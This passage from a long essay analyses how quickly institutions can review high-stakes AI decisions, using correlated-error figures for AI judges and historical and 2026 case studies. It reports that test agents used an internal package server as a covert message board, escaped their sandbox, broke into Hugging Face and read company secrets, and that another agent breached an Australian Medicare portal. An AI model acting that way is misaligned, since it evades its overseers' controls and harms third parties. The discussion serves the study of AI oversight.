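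To add partial dependence to the earlier figures, suppose that the three reviewers share one judgement with probability c and otherwise judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then c.

| Correlation | All three: harmful passed | All three: good passed | Two of three: harmful passed | Two of three: good passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 51% | 2.8% | 90% |
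| 0.4 | 4.1% | 63% | 5.7% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 8.0% | 74% | 8.6% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |

If the three reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, requiring unanimity lets through about forty times as many harmful acts as it would if their errors were independent. If their errors are completely correlated, three reviewers are no better than one.

Tests of current AI systems suggest that 0.4 is a reasonable figure for the average correlation between AI reviewers' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. By a standard formula, n judges with average correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these nine are equivalent to about 2.2.

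Using AIs from different developers helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still did better than any single member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not get rid of the shared errors.

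Better AI may make the problem worse. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) find that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The second also finds that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Reviewers of a pivotal act would want the most capable AIs to check the AI carrying it out, but those are the most likely to share its blind spots. All of these studies use ordinary tasks with known answers, so the figures for judging a pivotal act could be quite different.

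*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Spiro asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information.

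Spiro found no clear sign that the AIs' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but his test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he measured. These forecasters were also unusually skilled, and officials reading a summary under time pressure may be easier to mislead.

The best response is to make at least one reviewer independent. Suppose two of the three reviewers rely only on the same AI briefing, while the third works from the raw test results with different tools and staff. If approval must be unanimous, the panel then approves 1 percent of harmful acts and 64 percent of good ones. The independent reviewer blocks nine-tenths of the harmful acts that a panel relying only on the briefing would approve, whereas another reviewer using that briefing would block none of them.

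Reviewers who work independently can't correct each other's mistakes through discussion, which Bostrom and colleagues recommend as the first defence against the unilateralist's curse. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* sensibly suggests that people think separately and act together. Reviewers could write down their verdicts before they discuss them. Agreement between people who don't usually agree would then be stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues.

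An independent reviewer can't catch an error that is in all the available evidence. If the AI behaves well in every test anyone can run but differently in the real operation, the reviewer will also approve it. Dietrich and List's limit then applies to the whole panel.

### Actors who ignore the checks

The remaining objection is that review restrains only those who submit to it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to respect a majority vote, and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. Similarly, a conscientious developer would wait for approval before carrying out a pivotal act while a reckless one would not, so the checks might mainly let the reckless one act first.

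Restraint by the others still reduces the danger. Suppose the reckless developer has a 40 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, while the other four each have a 10 percent chance. If all five act on their own judgement, the chance that at least one carries out the act is 61 percent. If the four act only when at least three of them agree, it falls to 40 percent, and no amount of care by them can bring it below the reckless developer's own 40 percent chance of error.

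The objection is stronger when a conscientious developer could have prevented the reckless one's catastrophe. The four then need to approve a good act as well as avoid a bad one, and the two-out-of-three rule blocks 10 percent of good acts. But a conscientious developer's plan can still be unsound, and in the running example an unreviewed act has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Ignoring the time it takes, majority review is better than acting unreviewed if never acting is worth more than about 0.14. Someone who thinks reckless rivals leave the world a smaller chance than that should prefer to act at once, or to accept one approval out of three, which does about as well.

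A better remedy is to make the checks compulsory for everyone. A government can require every developer in its territory to get approval, including those that would otherwise never ask for it, but it has no such power abroad. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that nations might deny a vote to anyone who won't accept the result. That gives a nation some reason to comply, though not much if it is confident that it can act alone.

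Even a compulsory rule about pivotal acts would not cover the careless laboratory in Yudkowsky's example, because it never proposes a pivotal act. To stop the laboratory, someone would need the power to refuse permission for its training run.

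## Past decisions in which delay mattered

Most of the durations and error rates used so far are guesses, and real decisions offer a rough check on them. Four things matter in each of the six cases below: how much time the decision-makers had, how much they used, what changed in the meantime, and whether review or something else caused the change. Three of the cases are twentieth-century crises. The other three are OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 about whether to stop a test, when to report a break-in and when to release a model.

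### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. According to the National Security Archive's *Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (2019), the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the weapon, and it could have tried to stop its main rival from building one. That would have been very close to the kind of pivotal act Yudkowsky has in mind, and the time available was about seven times the seven-month budget.

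The military historian Gentile writes that the notion of preventive war became widespread after 1945. But it meant attacking first, which went against a powerful American ideal, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it. This taboo probably did more to prevent an attack than any formal review. It also made review less likely, since officials can't easily examine a plan that nobody will state openly. The best-known written rejection of preventive war is in the policy paper NSC-68, from April 1950, seven months after the first Soviet atomic test. NSC-68 argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government give in.

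The shortage of bombs was an even bigger problem in the earlier years. Declassified figures that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982 show nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. According to Holloway, a historian of the nuclear arms race, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up a committee in 1948 to examine how effective an atomic air attack would be. In May 1949 the committee reported that attacking seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. This was a real technical check that could have stopped a plan, but it came when the American lead had only three months left.

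The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but for most of that time it had too few bombs to win the war that some people were proposing. Waiting made an attack more feasible as the stockpile grew, until the Soviet test made it much more dangerous. A developer that uses its lead to make its AI trustworthy enough for a pivotal act would have the same reason to wait until late in that lead.

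It would also need to know when the lead would end, and the American government got this badly wrong. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The first Soviet test came eight weeks later. An American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris in early September, so the monopoly was already over when Washington found out.

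President Truman had years during the American nuclear monopoly in which to order an attack and never did, so the case offers little support for the claim that institutions are too slow to use a lead. It fits Bostrom's point that an organisation may choose not to act. It is harder to judge whether Truman was right. The Soviet bomb led to decades of nuclear danger, but a preventive war would have killed a great many people and, on the committee's evidence, might well have failed.

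### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. A CIA official told him that the missiles could all be operational within two weeks, and that one could be ready much sooner. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings with his advisers, so historians can follow how their opinions changed.

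On the first day, most of the group favoured an air strike. Kennedy said near the end of their first meeting that the United States would certainly take out the missiles. By 20 October he preferred a naval blockade. He announced it on television on 22 October, and it began two days later. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

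Much of the change came from scrutiny. As military planners added airfields and air defences to the list of targets, the proposed strike on a few missile sites grew into hundreds of sorties. The Air Force general who would have commanded it told Kennedy on 21 October that he couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Some advisers compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor. Supporters of the strike and of the blockade separately wrote out their plans, then exchanged and criticised them. In an interview that December, Kennedy said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently.

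The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence in this section that a short delay can prevent a catastrophe, although some of the familiar story comes from participants with reputations to protect. Robert Kennedy's memoir presents him as an early opponent of an air strike on Cuba. The historian Sheldon Stern, who studied the White House recordings, found that Robert often argued for harsher action than President Kennedy wanted.

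The review also missed what may have been the most important fact, which was that nuclear warheads for short-range weapons had already reached Cuba. Americans learned this only in 1992. The CIA had also greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. Planners expected that an invasion might follow the air strike, and Soviet troops could have used nuclear weapons against the landing forces. Kennedy's advisers rejected the more dangerous option without knowing the full risk. Another week of meetings probably wouldn't have revealed it, so the benefit came from examining the plan's known weaknesses and taking them seriously.

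Waiting also made an air strike riskier than it had been on 16 October, because by the 20th the CIA believed that the Soviets could probably fire eight of the missiles that day. The delay weakened the blockade much less, since it didn't depend on acting before the missiles were ready. But the blockade was also dangerous. On 27 October American naval crews dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

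Only ten days passed between the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and the start of the American blockade. Kennedy saved time by informing his main allies rather than asking them. He sent the former secretary of state Dean Acheson to Paris on the day of the announcement, and when President de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform, Acheson said to inform. The armed forces also had plans ready for air strikes and an invasion. A head of government can evidently authorise a very dangerous act in about a week if everyone recognises the threat at once and the tools are familiar. A pivotal act would use an unfamiliar tool, so the technical checking would probably take much longer than it did for Kennedy.

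### Rwanda

In Rwanda in 1994, delay was disastrous. On 11 January Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, reported that an informant had told him of hidden weapons and plans to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Dallaire wanted to raid the arms caches, but UN headquarters refused. The killing began twelve weeks later, after someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane on 6 April. On 21 April the UN Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force, which had started the month with about 2,500 soldiers, to 270. On 17 May it reversed that decision and authorised 5,500.

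Authorisation came about six weeks after the killing began, and deployment took even longer. An independent inquiry commissioned by the UN found that the force had only 550 troops on 25 July, more than two months after the vote. By then a Tutsi-led rebel army had ended the genocide by winning the civil war. The inquiry put the number of dead at about 800,000 in roughly a hundred days, an average of 8,000 a day.

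Very little of this delay was spent on review. A declassified Pentagon paper from 1 May warned that a finding of genocide could commit the US government to doing something. Officials who avoided the word "genocide" for that reason were postponing recognition, and extra time would not have improved their decision. The Security Council eventually changed course because reports of the massacres became impossible to ignore.

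The same governments could move quickly when they wanted to. French and Belgian soldiers landed within four days of the start of the killing to evacuate foreigners, and then left. When France offered in June to send its own force, the Council approved it on 22 June and French troops crossed the border the next day. Critics say that operation helped some of the killers escape, so speed did not guarantee a good result. But it shows that the six-week delay was due more to reluctance than to procedure.

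Historians disagree about how many people a faster decision would have saved. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2000 that President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, and that moving a large force to Rwanda would have taken weeks. He estimated that even the largest realistic intervention would have saved about 125,000 of the half a million Tutsi who, by his count, died. Alison Des Forges, who investigated the genocide for Human Rights Watch, replied that officials had known much earlier. The American colonel Scott Feil, drawing on a panel of military experts, concluded in a 1998 study that 5,000 well-equipped troops arriving between 7 and 21 April could have prevented much of the killing.

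Much of the dispute is about when governments could have recognised the Rwandan genocide. On Kuperman's account, most of the victims would still have died if an intervention had been authorised instantly on 20 April, because the killing was fast and the intervention would have been slow to carry out. Des Forges attributes the loss to people who had the information and didn't act on it. A government attempting a pivotal act could also shorten its meetings and still be late for either reason.

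### Stopping the tests at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the times of many of the events to the minute. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can exploit security flaws. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages and eventually to get out.

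On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity. They traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaws it had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

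In the two weeks between the first alert and the attack, OpenAI repaired the server rather than stopping the tests for good. On 27 June, people with relevant knowledge reviewed the activity and could have recommended a halt, but they quickly reached the wrong conclusion. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

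Leaving the tests running while staff investigated also had little benefit, since stopping them would only have lost some research time. A stopped test can be restarted, so the economists' argument for keeping a choice open favours stopping first. The same argument favours delaying a pivotal act, because the act can't be undone.

The monitoring tool raised a later alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents stole credentials and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own store. They also took full control of one of its machines and created a new administrator account. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental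 attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected it as a customer. OpenAI made the connection after it reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI then acted faster than its public announcements suggest. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. The 29 days between tracing the attack and this announcement therefore overstate how long OpenAI took to decide.

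Under a new rule described in the same announcement, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The rule authorises a reversible step in advance and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under such a rule, staff could have paused the runs by 12:33 on 19 July, two hours before the agents read the secrets. But they might not have known what to pause, because they connected the alert with ExploitGym only later. The rule also depends on monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

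Outsiders can't fully check this account of the decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI agents, for an independent analysis of only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out both early alerts and the afternoon of 19 July. The reviewers could study what the agents did during the attack, but their task did not include the choice to let the run continue.

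### Telling the Australian government

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

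OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the breach, during a search through billions of past agent runs. It emailed the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice it for nearly 36 hours. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

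According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a search through billions of runs could produce many false alarms. But Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email, including a weekend. OpenAI's description made that easier, but OpenAI could have sent it much earlier.

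The extra checking has no known benefit to weigh against the risk. Other attackers could have found the flaw before Services Australia learned of it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, later claimed AI had cut the usual time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it from about two and a half years to ten hours. Even if ten hours is far too low for most flaws, 29 days was a long time to leave this one unreported. A mistaken warning is also easy to correct, so the case for certainty before acting is weak.

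OpenAI also had a way to reach senior officials. HeadTopics reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for how it had handled its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

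The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, faster than many people might expect. Accepting them did not immediately change anything, however. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". In November the government had not said how soon companies would have to report, and it expected to introduce legislation in 2027. It also kept the review's findings secret, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the review was. For a pivotal act, a government might similarly produce advice in two months but need much longer to change the law.

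### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also had to decide when to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities first published in 2023, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

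On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. In those 27 days, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training systems, added monitoring, and decided to limit the most advanced cyber abilities at first to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

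Review seems to have worked here, since it delayed the release and the released model was more restricted than it might otherwise have been. But nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to let government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra, but neither they nor any other outside body had to approve the release. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

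Some stages can be much faster than the time budget assumed. It allowed five months for recognition, technical checking and authorisation in sequence, but OpenAI recognised a possible Critical capability after a few days of tests, and finished its checks and approved the release in under four weeks. Having a written threshold ready years in advance probably helped, much as Holmes would predict. A pivotal act would probably take longer to approve than a product release, which is legal and part of an AI company's normal business. OpenAI could also restrict or withdraw Astra if something went wrong, whereas an attack on the world's AI chips could not be withdrawn.

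### What is missing from the record

None of these cases is a pivotal act. The atomic monopoly comes closest, but nobody carried out the attack, so we can't know how long it would have taken or whether it would have worked. Kennedy was deciding about weapons that both sides understood. In Rwanda, the proposed act was a rescue that threatened no rival great power. The cases from OpenAI concern a pause, a warning and a product release, all much easier to reverse than the destruction of other countries' computers.

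The cases are also famous, or at least public, because of how they turned out. People study Cuba because a week of argument seems to have prevented a war, and Rwanda because delay led to so many deaths. Delays that made no difference are rarely investigated. The OpenAI cases became public only because the company found and disclosed them, and there may be more. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI was reviewing agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times. The share of these cases in which delay helped is therefore very weak evidence of how often it helps in general.

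A more serious gap is that no historians survive a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose a hundred worlds rush their decision in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and the resulting war destroys 30 of them. Historians would remain only in the other 70, so every history of the crisis would describe a rushed decision that humanity survived.

Suppose officials in 100 worlds rush a decision and humanity dies out in 30 of them, while officials in another 100 worlds take a week to think and humanity dies out in only 10. Historians in the 70 surviving worlds that rushed and the 90 that waited would all record that humanity survived, so survival alone can't show them which policy was safer. The same is true if waiting is more dangerous, as Yudkowsky fears, because no historians would be left in a world where officials deliberated until a careless laboratory killed everyone.

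Near misses and smaller disasters help to fill this gap. The Soviet submarine off Cuba is evidence of how close war came, and Rwanda shows the harm that slow authorisation can do in a disaster short of extinction. But applying these cases to extinction requires extrapolation, and the historian Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace context and uncertainty, which disappoints policymakers who want general lessons. How long past decisions took is probably a better guide to future ones than how they turned out. The Cuban crisis shows that a president can decide within a week, but it is much weaker evidence that a week of discussion will usually produce the right answer.

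### The six cases compared

| Case | Time available | Time used | What changed meanwhile | What review did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | 49 months | All of it, with no attack | The American stockpile grew, and the Soviet bomb came years earlier than expected | Found in May 1949 that an atomic attack would not win a war; the taboo on striking first probably mattered more |
| Cuba, 1962 | About two weeks, by the CIA's first estimate | 8 days from photographs to announcement, 10 to blockade | Support moved from an air strike to a blockade, while some missiles became ready | Exposed weaknesses in the air strike and changed the decision |
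| Rwanda, 1994 | 12 weeks from the warning to the killing, then none | 6 weeks to authorise troops, and at least 10 more without most of them | About 800,000 people died | Very little; mounting evidence of massacres changed the decision |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 14 days from first alert to attack | 22 days from first alert to stopping the tests | Agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Wrongly let the tests continue in June |
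| Medicare, 2026 | No fixed deadline, but the flaw was open to other attackers | 29 days from OpenAI's internal record to its email, then 9 to reach the Prime Minister's office | OpenAI checked its facts | No known improvement from the wait |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | No fixed deadline | 27 days from announcement to rollout | OpenAI strengthened safeguards and restricted access | Changed the terms of release, with no outside veto |

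## Whether pivotal processes fit the time available

Kennedy could decide on a blockade within days because he informed his allies instead of asking them, while the Security Council needed six weeks to authorise troops for Rwanda. A pivotal process is probably slower than a pivotal act because it needs the consent of many governments and companies. But governments can start much of the process years before a developer has the capability to carry out a pivotal act.

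### Critch's case for sharing the work

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that an AI weak enough to be harmless could not stop everyone else from building AGI. Yudkowsky sees this as a reason to prepare one very powerful AI with great care, but Critch thinks it counts against concentrating so much power in one place.

He thinks a shared route is safer because institutions can change the world one piece at a time. He also thinks it is easier, because nobody alarms others by seeming about to change everything alone, and no laboratory has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies. A chief executive who hired such people would have to wonder whether one of them might take the AI on a memory stick and use it against him.

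Yudkowsky thought Critch's network of pulse devices sounded mild only because it was vague, and he wanted the violence spelled out. He asked sarcastically whether drones would kill the political leaders who objected, and who would control the drones. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example so that the frightening part would be obvious.

Another reader thought that a non-nuclear pulse device probably needs an explosive charge, so the network would amount to missiles aimed at data centres, and a false alarm would launch one. Another argued that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would also be complex enough for that AI to hack.

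These objections seriously weaken the example, but they weaken the general idea less, because a process can also include steps that frighten nobody, such as securing software or counting AI chips. Whether a piecemeal approach is safer depends on how much those steps reduce the danger by themselves. Suppose the hazard rate is 3 percent a month and a group of states needs two years to end the danger. If nothing improves until the last month, the world has a 48 percent chance of getting through the two years safely. If each six months of work removes a quarter of the original hazard, the chance rises to 63 percent. But if only enforcement reduces the danger, and enforcement comes last, the chance stays at 48 percent.

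### More consents, but an earlier start

Suppose ten governments must all agree, and each takes a median of seven months to decide, with the same spread as in the earlier calculations. If they decided one after another, they would need 84 months on average. If they all started together, the median would be about 17 months, because everyone would have to wait for the slowest. If agreement from any eight were enough, the median would fall to about 10 months, but this only works if the other two can't build a dangerous AI themselves.

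Even 10 months is longer than the lead a company or the US government seems likely to have. A process that starts only when somebody takes the lead is therefore less likely to finish in time than a pivotal act. But governments can count chips, train inspectors and pass laws before anyone has a dangerous capability, whereas permission for a pivotal act is hard to write in advance. A process that starts early has until the danger begins, which may be years away.

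Governments can also correct a process while it is under way. If one country's monitoring equipment gives false alarms, other countries can install something better, whereas a developer gets only one attempt at destroying the world's chips.

Governments can start early, before the race is close, but many won't want to because they will have less evidence of danger and so less reason to agree.

### Fifty years or five

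Rob Bensinger estimated that it would take fifty years for governments to see AI cause smaller disasters, react, notice what was wrong with their reaction and try again, while researchers and then policymakers came to agree on the danger and what to do about it. In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, replied with the example of arms control.

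Bensinger based his own forecast of one to five years partly on the board game Go. He said that AI went from being unable to beat a professional in a standard game to being unbeatable by any human in less than a year. It actually took about fifteen months, from AlphaGo's first win over a professional in October 2015 to its successor's sixty straight wins around New Year 2017, but that hardly weakens his point. He thought humanity might still succeed in so short a time, but not by building consensus over decades.

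Belfield answered that states can agree on monitored arms control in less than five years. He expected dangerous AI to come within reach of the major states first, then of smaller states and large companies, and finally of individuals. The major states could therefore agree among themselves, stop the technology from spreading to other countries, and then regulate companies and individuals at home.

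His examples look slower if one counts until the agreements took effect.

| Agreement | Proposal or start of talks | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles and missile defence | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |

The Biological Weapons Convention took more than six years to come into force, and it still did not bind everyone in practice. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades after signing it.

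Belfield dates the ideas behind the 1972 nuclear agreements to around 1960, about twelve years before the agreements were signed. In 2022 he compared the state of AI governance to early 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. If AI followed the same timetable, limits on AI would come about nine years after a hotline. But the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the nuclear talks, so they could have gone faster.

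The next table gives the chance that a process finishes in time, assuming its duration has the same proportional spread as before. The median durations of 2, 4 and 12 years roughly match New START, the time to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, and the full history of the 1972 nuclear agreements, respectively.

| Years available | Median of 2 years | Median of 4 years | Median of 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
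| 1 | 12% | 1% | under 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | under 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | over 99% | 94% | 38% |

Belfield's agreements would probably arrive in time if there were five years, the longest period Bensinger allows, but almost certainly not if there were only one. When the process starts matters as much as how fast it moves, since a four-year negotiation has the same chance whether it begins three years before the danger or begins with the danger and has three years to finish.

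### An agreement before deployment

Belfield proposes a smaller process for a government that learns a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government could accept this, or threaten sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. He thinks the least bad response is to negotiate an agreement on when and how anyone may deploy such an AI. He calls this a "short reflection" because states would settle some questions about the AI's purposes before deployment and leave the rest to the long period of thought that Soares and others want afterwards.

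The agreement would forbid deployment until the developer could prove that the AI was safe, and would list acceptable uses. Belfield expects easy agreement on medical research and clean energy, and nearly universal opposition to spreading one state's ideology. Physics research is harder to classify because it could lead to new weapons. Even using AI to prevent global catastrophes might be controversial, since it could require surveillance inside other countries. This would affect many pivotal acts, because a state that demanded the right to shut down foreign AI projects would be seeking approval for the use other states were most likely to refuse.

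The plan's main weakness is a commitment problem. A state may sincerely promise to use its AI only for medicine and energy, but once the AI makes that state far stronger than everyone else, nobody can punish it for changing its mind. Belfield suggests advance notice of large training runs, access to training data, and locks that stop the computers from running unless two states give permission. He isn't sure these would be enough.

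Two years is also very little time. At New START's pace, the negotiators would have about an even chance of finishing a treaty within it, and at the Biological Weapons Convention's pace, about one in eight. They would still need to install the locks and train the inspectors. A short reflection seems feasible mainly if other people have already built most of what is needed to check compliance.

### MIRI's draft agreement

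Some of MIRI's own researchers published a detailed plan for a pivotal process, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains the text of a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades. The researchers estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

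They describe six stages without saying how long each would take:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking AI chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems every year, and give notice of very large training runs.
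3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice.

The treaty would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training one with more than 10²². Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

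Negotiating the treaty could take years, but on its first day officials would begin monitoring every group of more than 10,000 H100s. They would reach groups of more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, and would spend two years finding the rest. This schedule assumes that governments have already been tracking the large groups, so most of the speed comes from earlier preparation.

Waiting makes the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the treaty's computing limit. After three more years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable AI in about 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research, which will be one of its least popular provisions. Delay makes the treaty gradually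 less useful, as inspectors have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips, whereas the chance for a pivotal act ends when a rival catches up.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not exist. A step-by-step plan does not create that will, though its early stages require much less of it.

### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, says the political will may come only after something goes badly wrong. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty, while China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. In a crisis, leaders have less time, opponents find it harder to block agreements, and countries lose more by doing nothing than by cooperating.

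Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to help if its cause is clear, the major powers suffer about equally, people trust the experts, and an institution already exists to coordinate the response. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a new international body for financial stability and stricter rules for banks. COVID-19 was at least as urgent but produced few lasting international institutions or rules, because governments argued about who was to blame and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything.

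They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance. The United States had a text for phasing out certain refrigerant gases ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. This is a good way to reconcile speed with review, because lawyers and scientists can criticise a draft for years without holding up anything urgent. If leaders have to write an agreement during the crisis, they may agree to whatever is proposed.

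A plan that relies on a crisis to bring about a treaty fails if the first serious disaster is an AI that kills everyone. Even after a smaller disaster, public attention may fade before governments have done anything binding. Wilkinson and colleagues think that globally agreed, binding rules to stop autonomous AI from making a crisis worse are "decades away at best", which is much closer to Bensinger's estimate than to Belfield's.

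### What governments and companies managed in 2026

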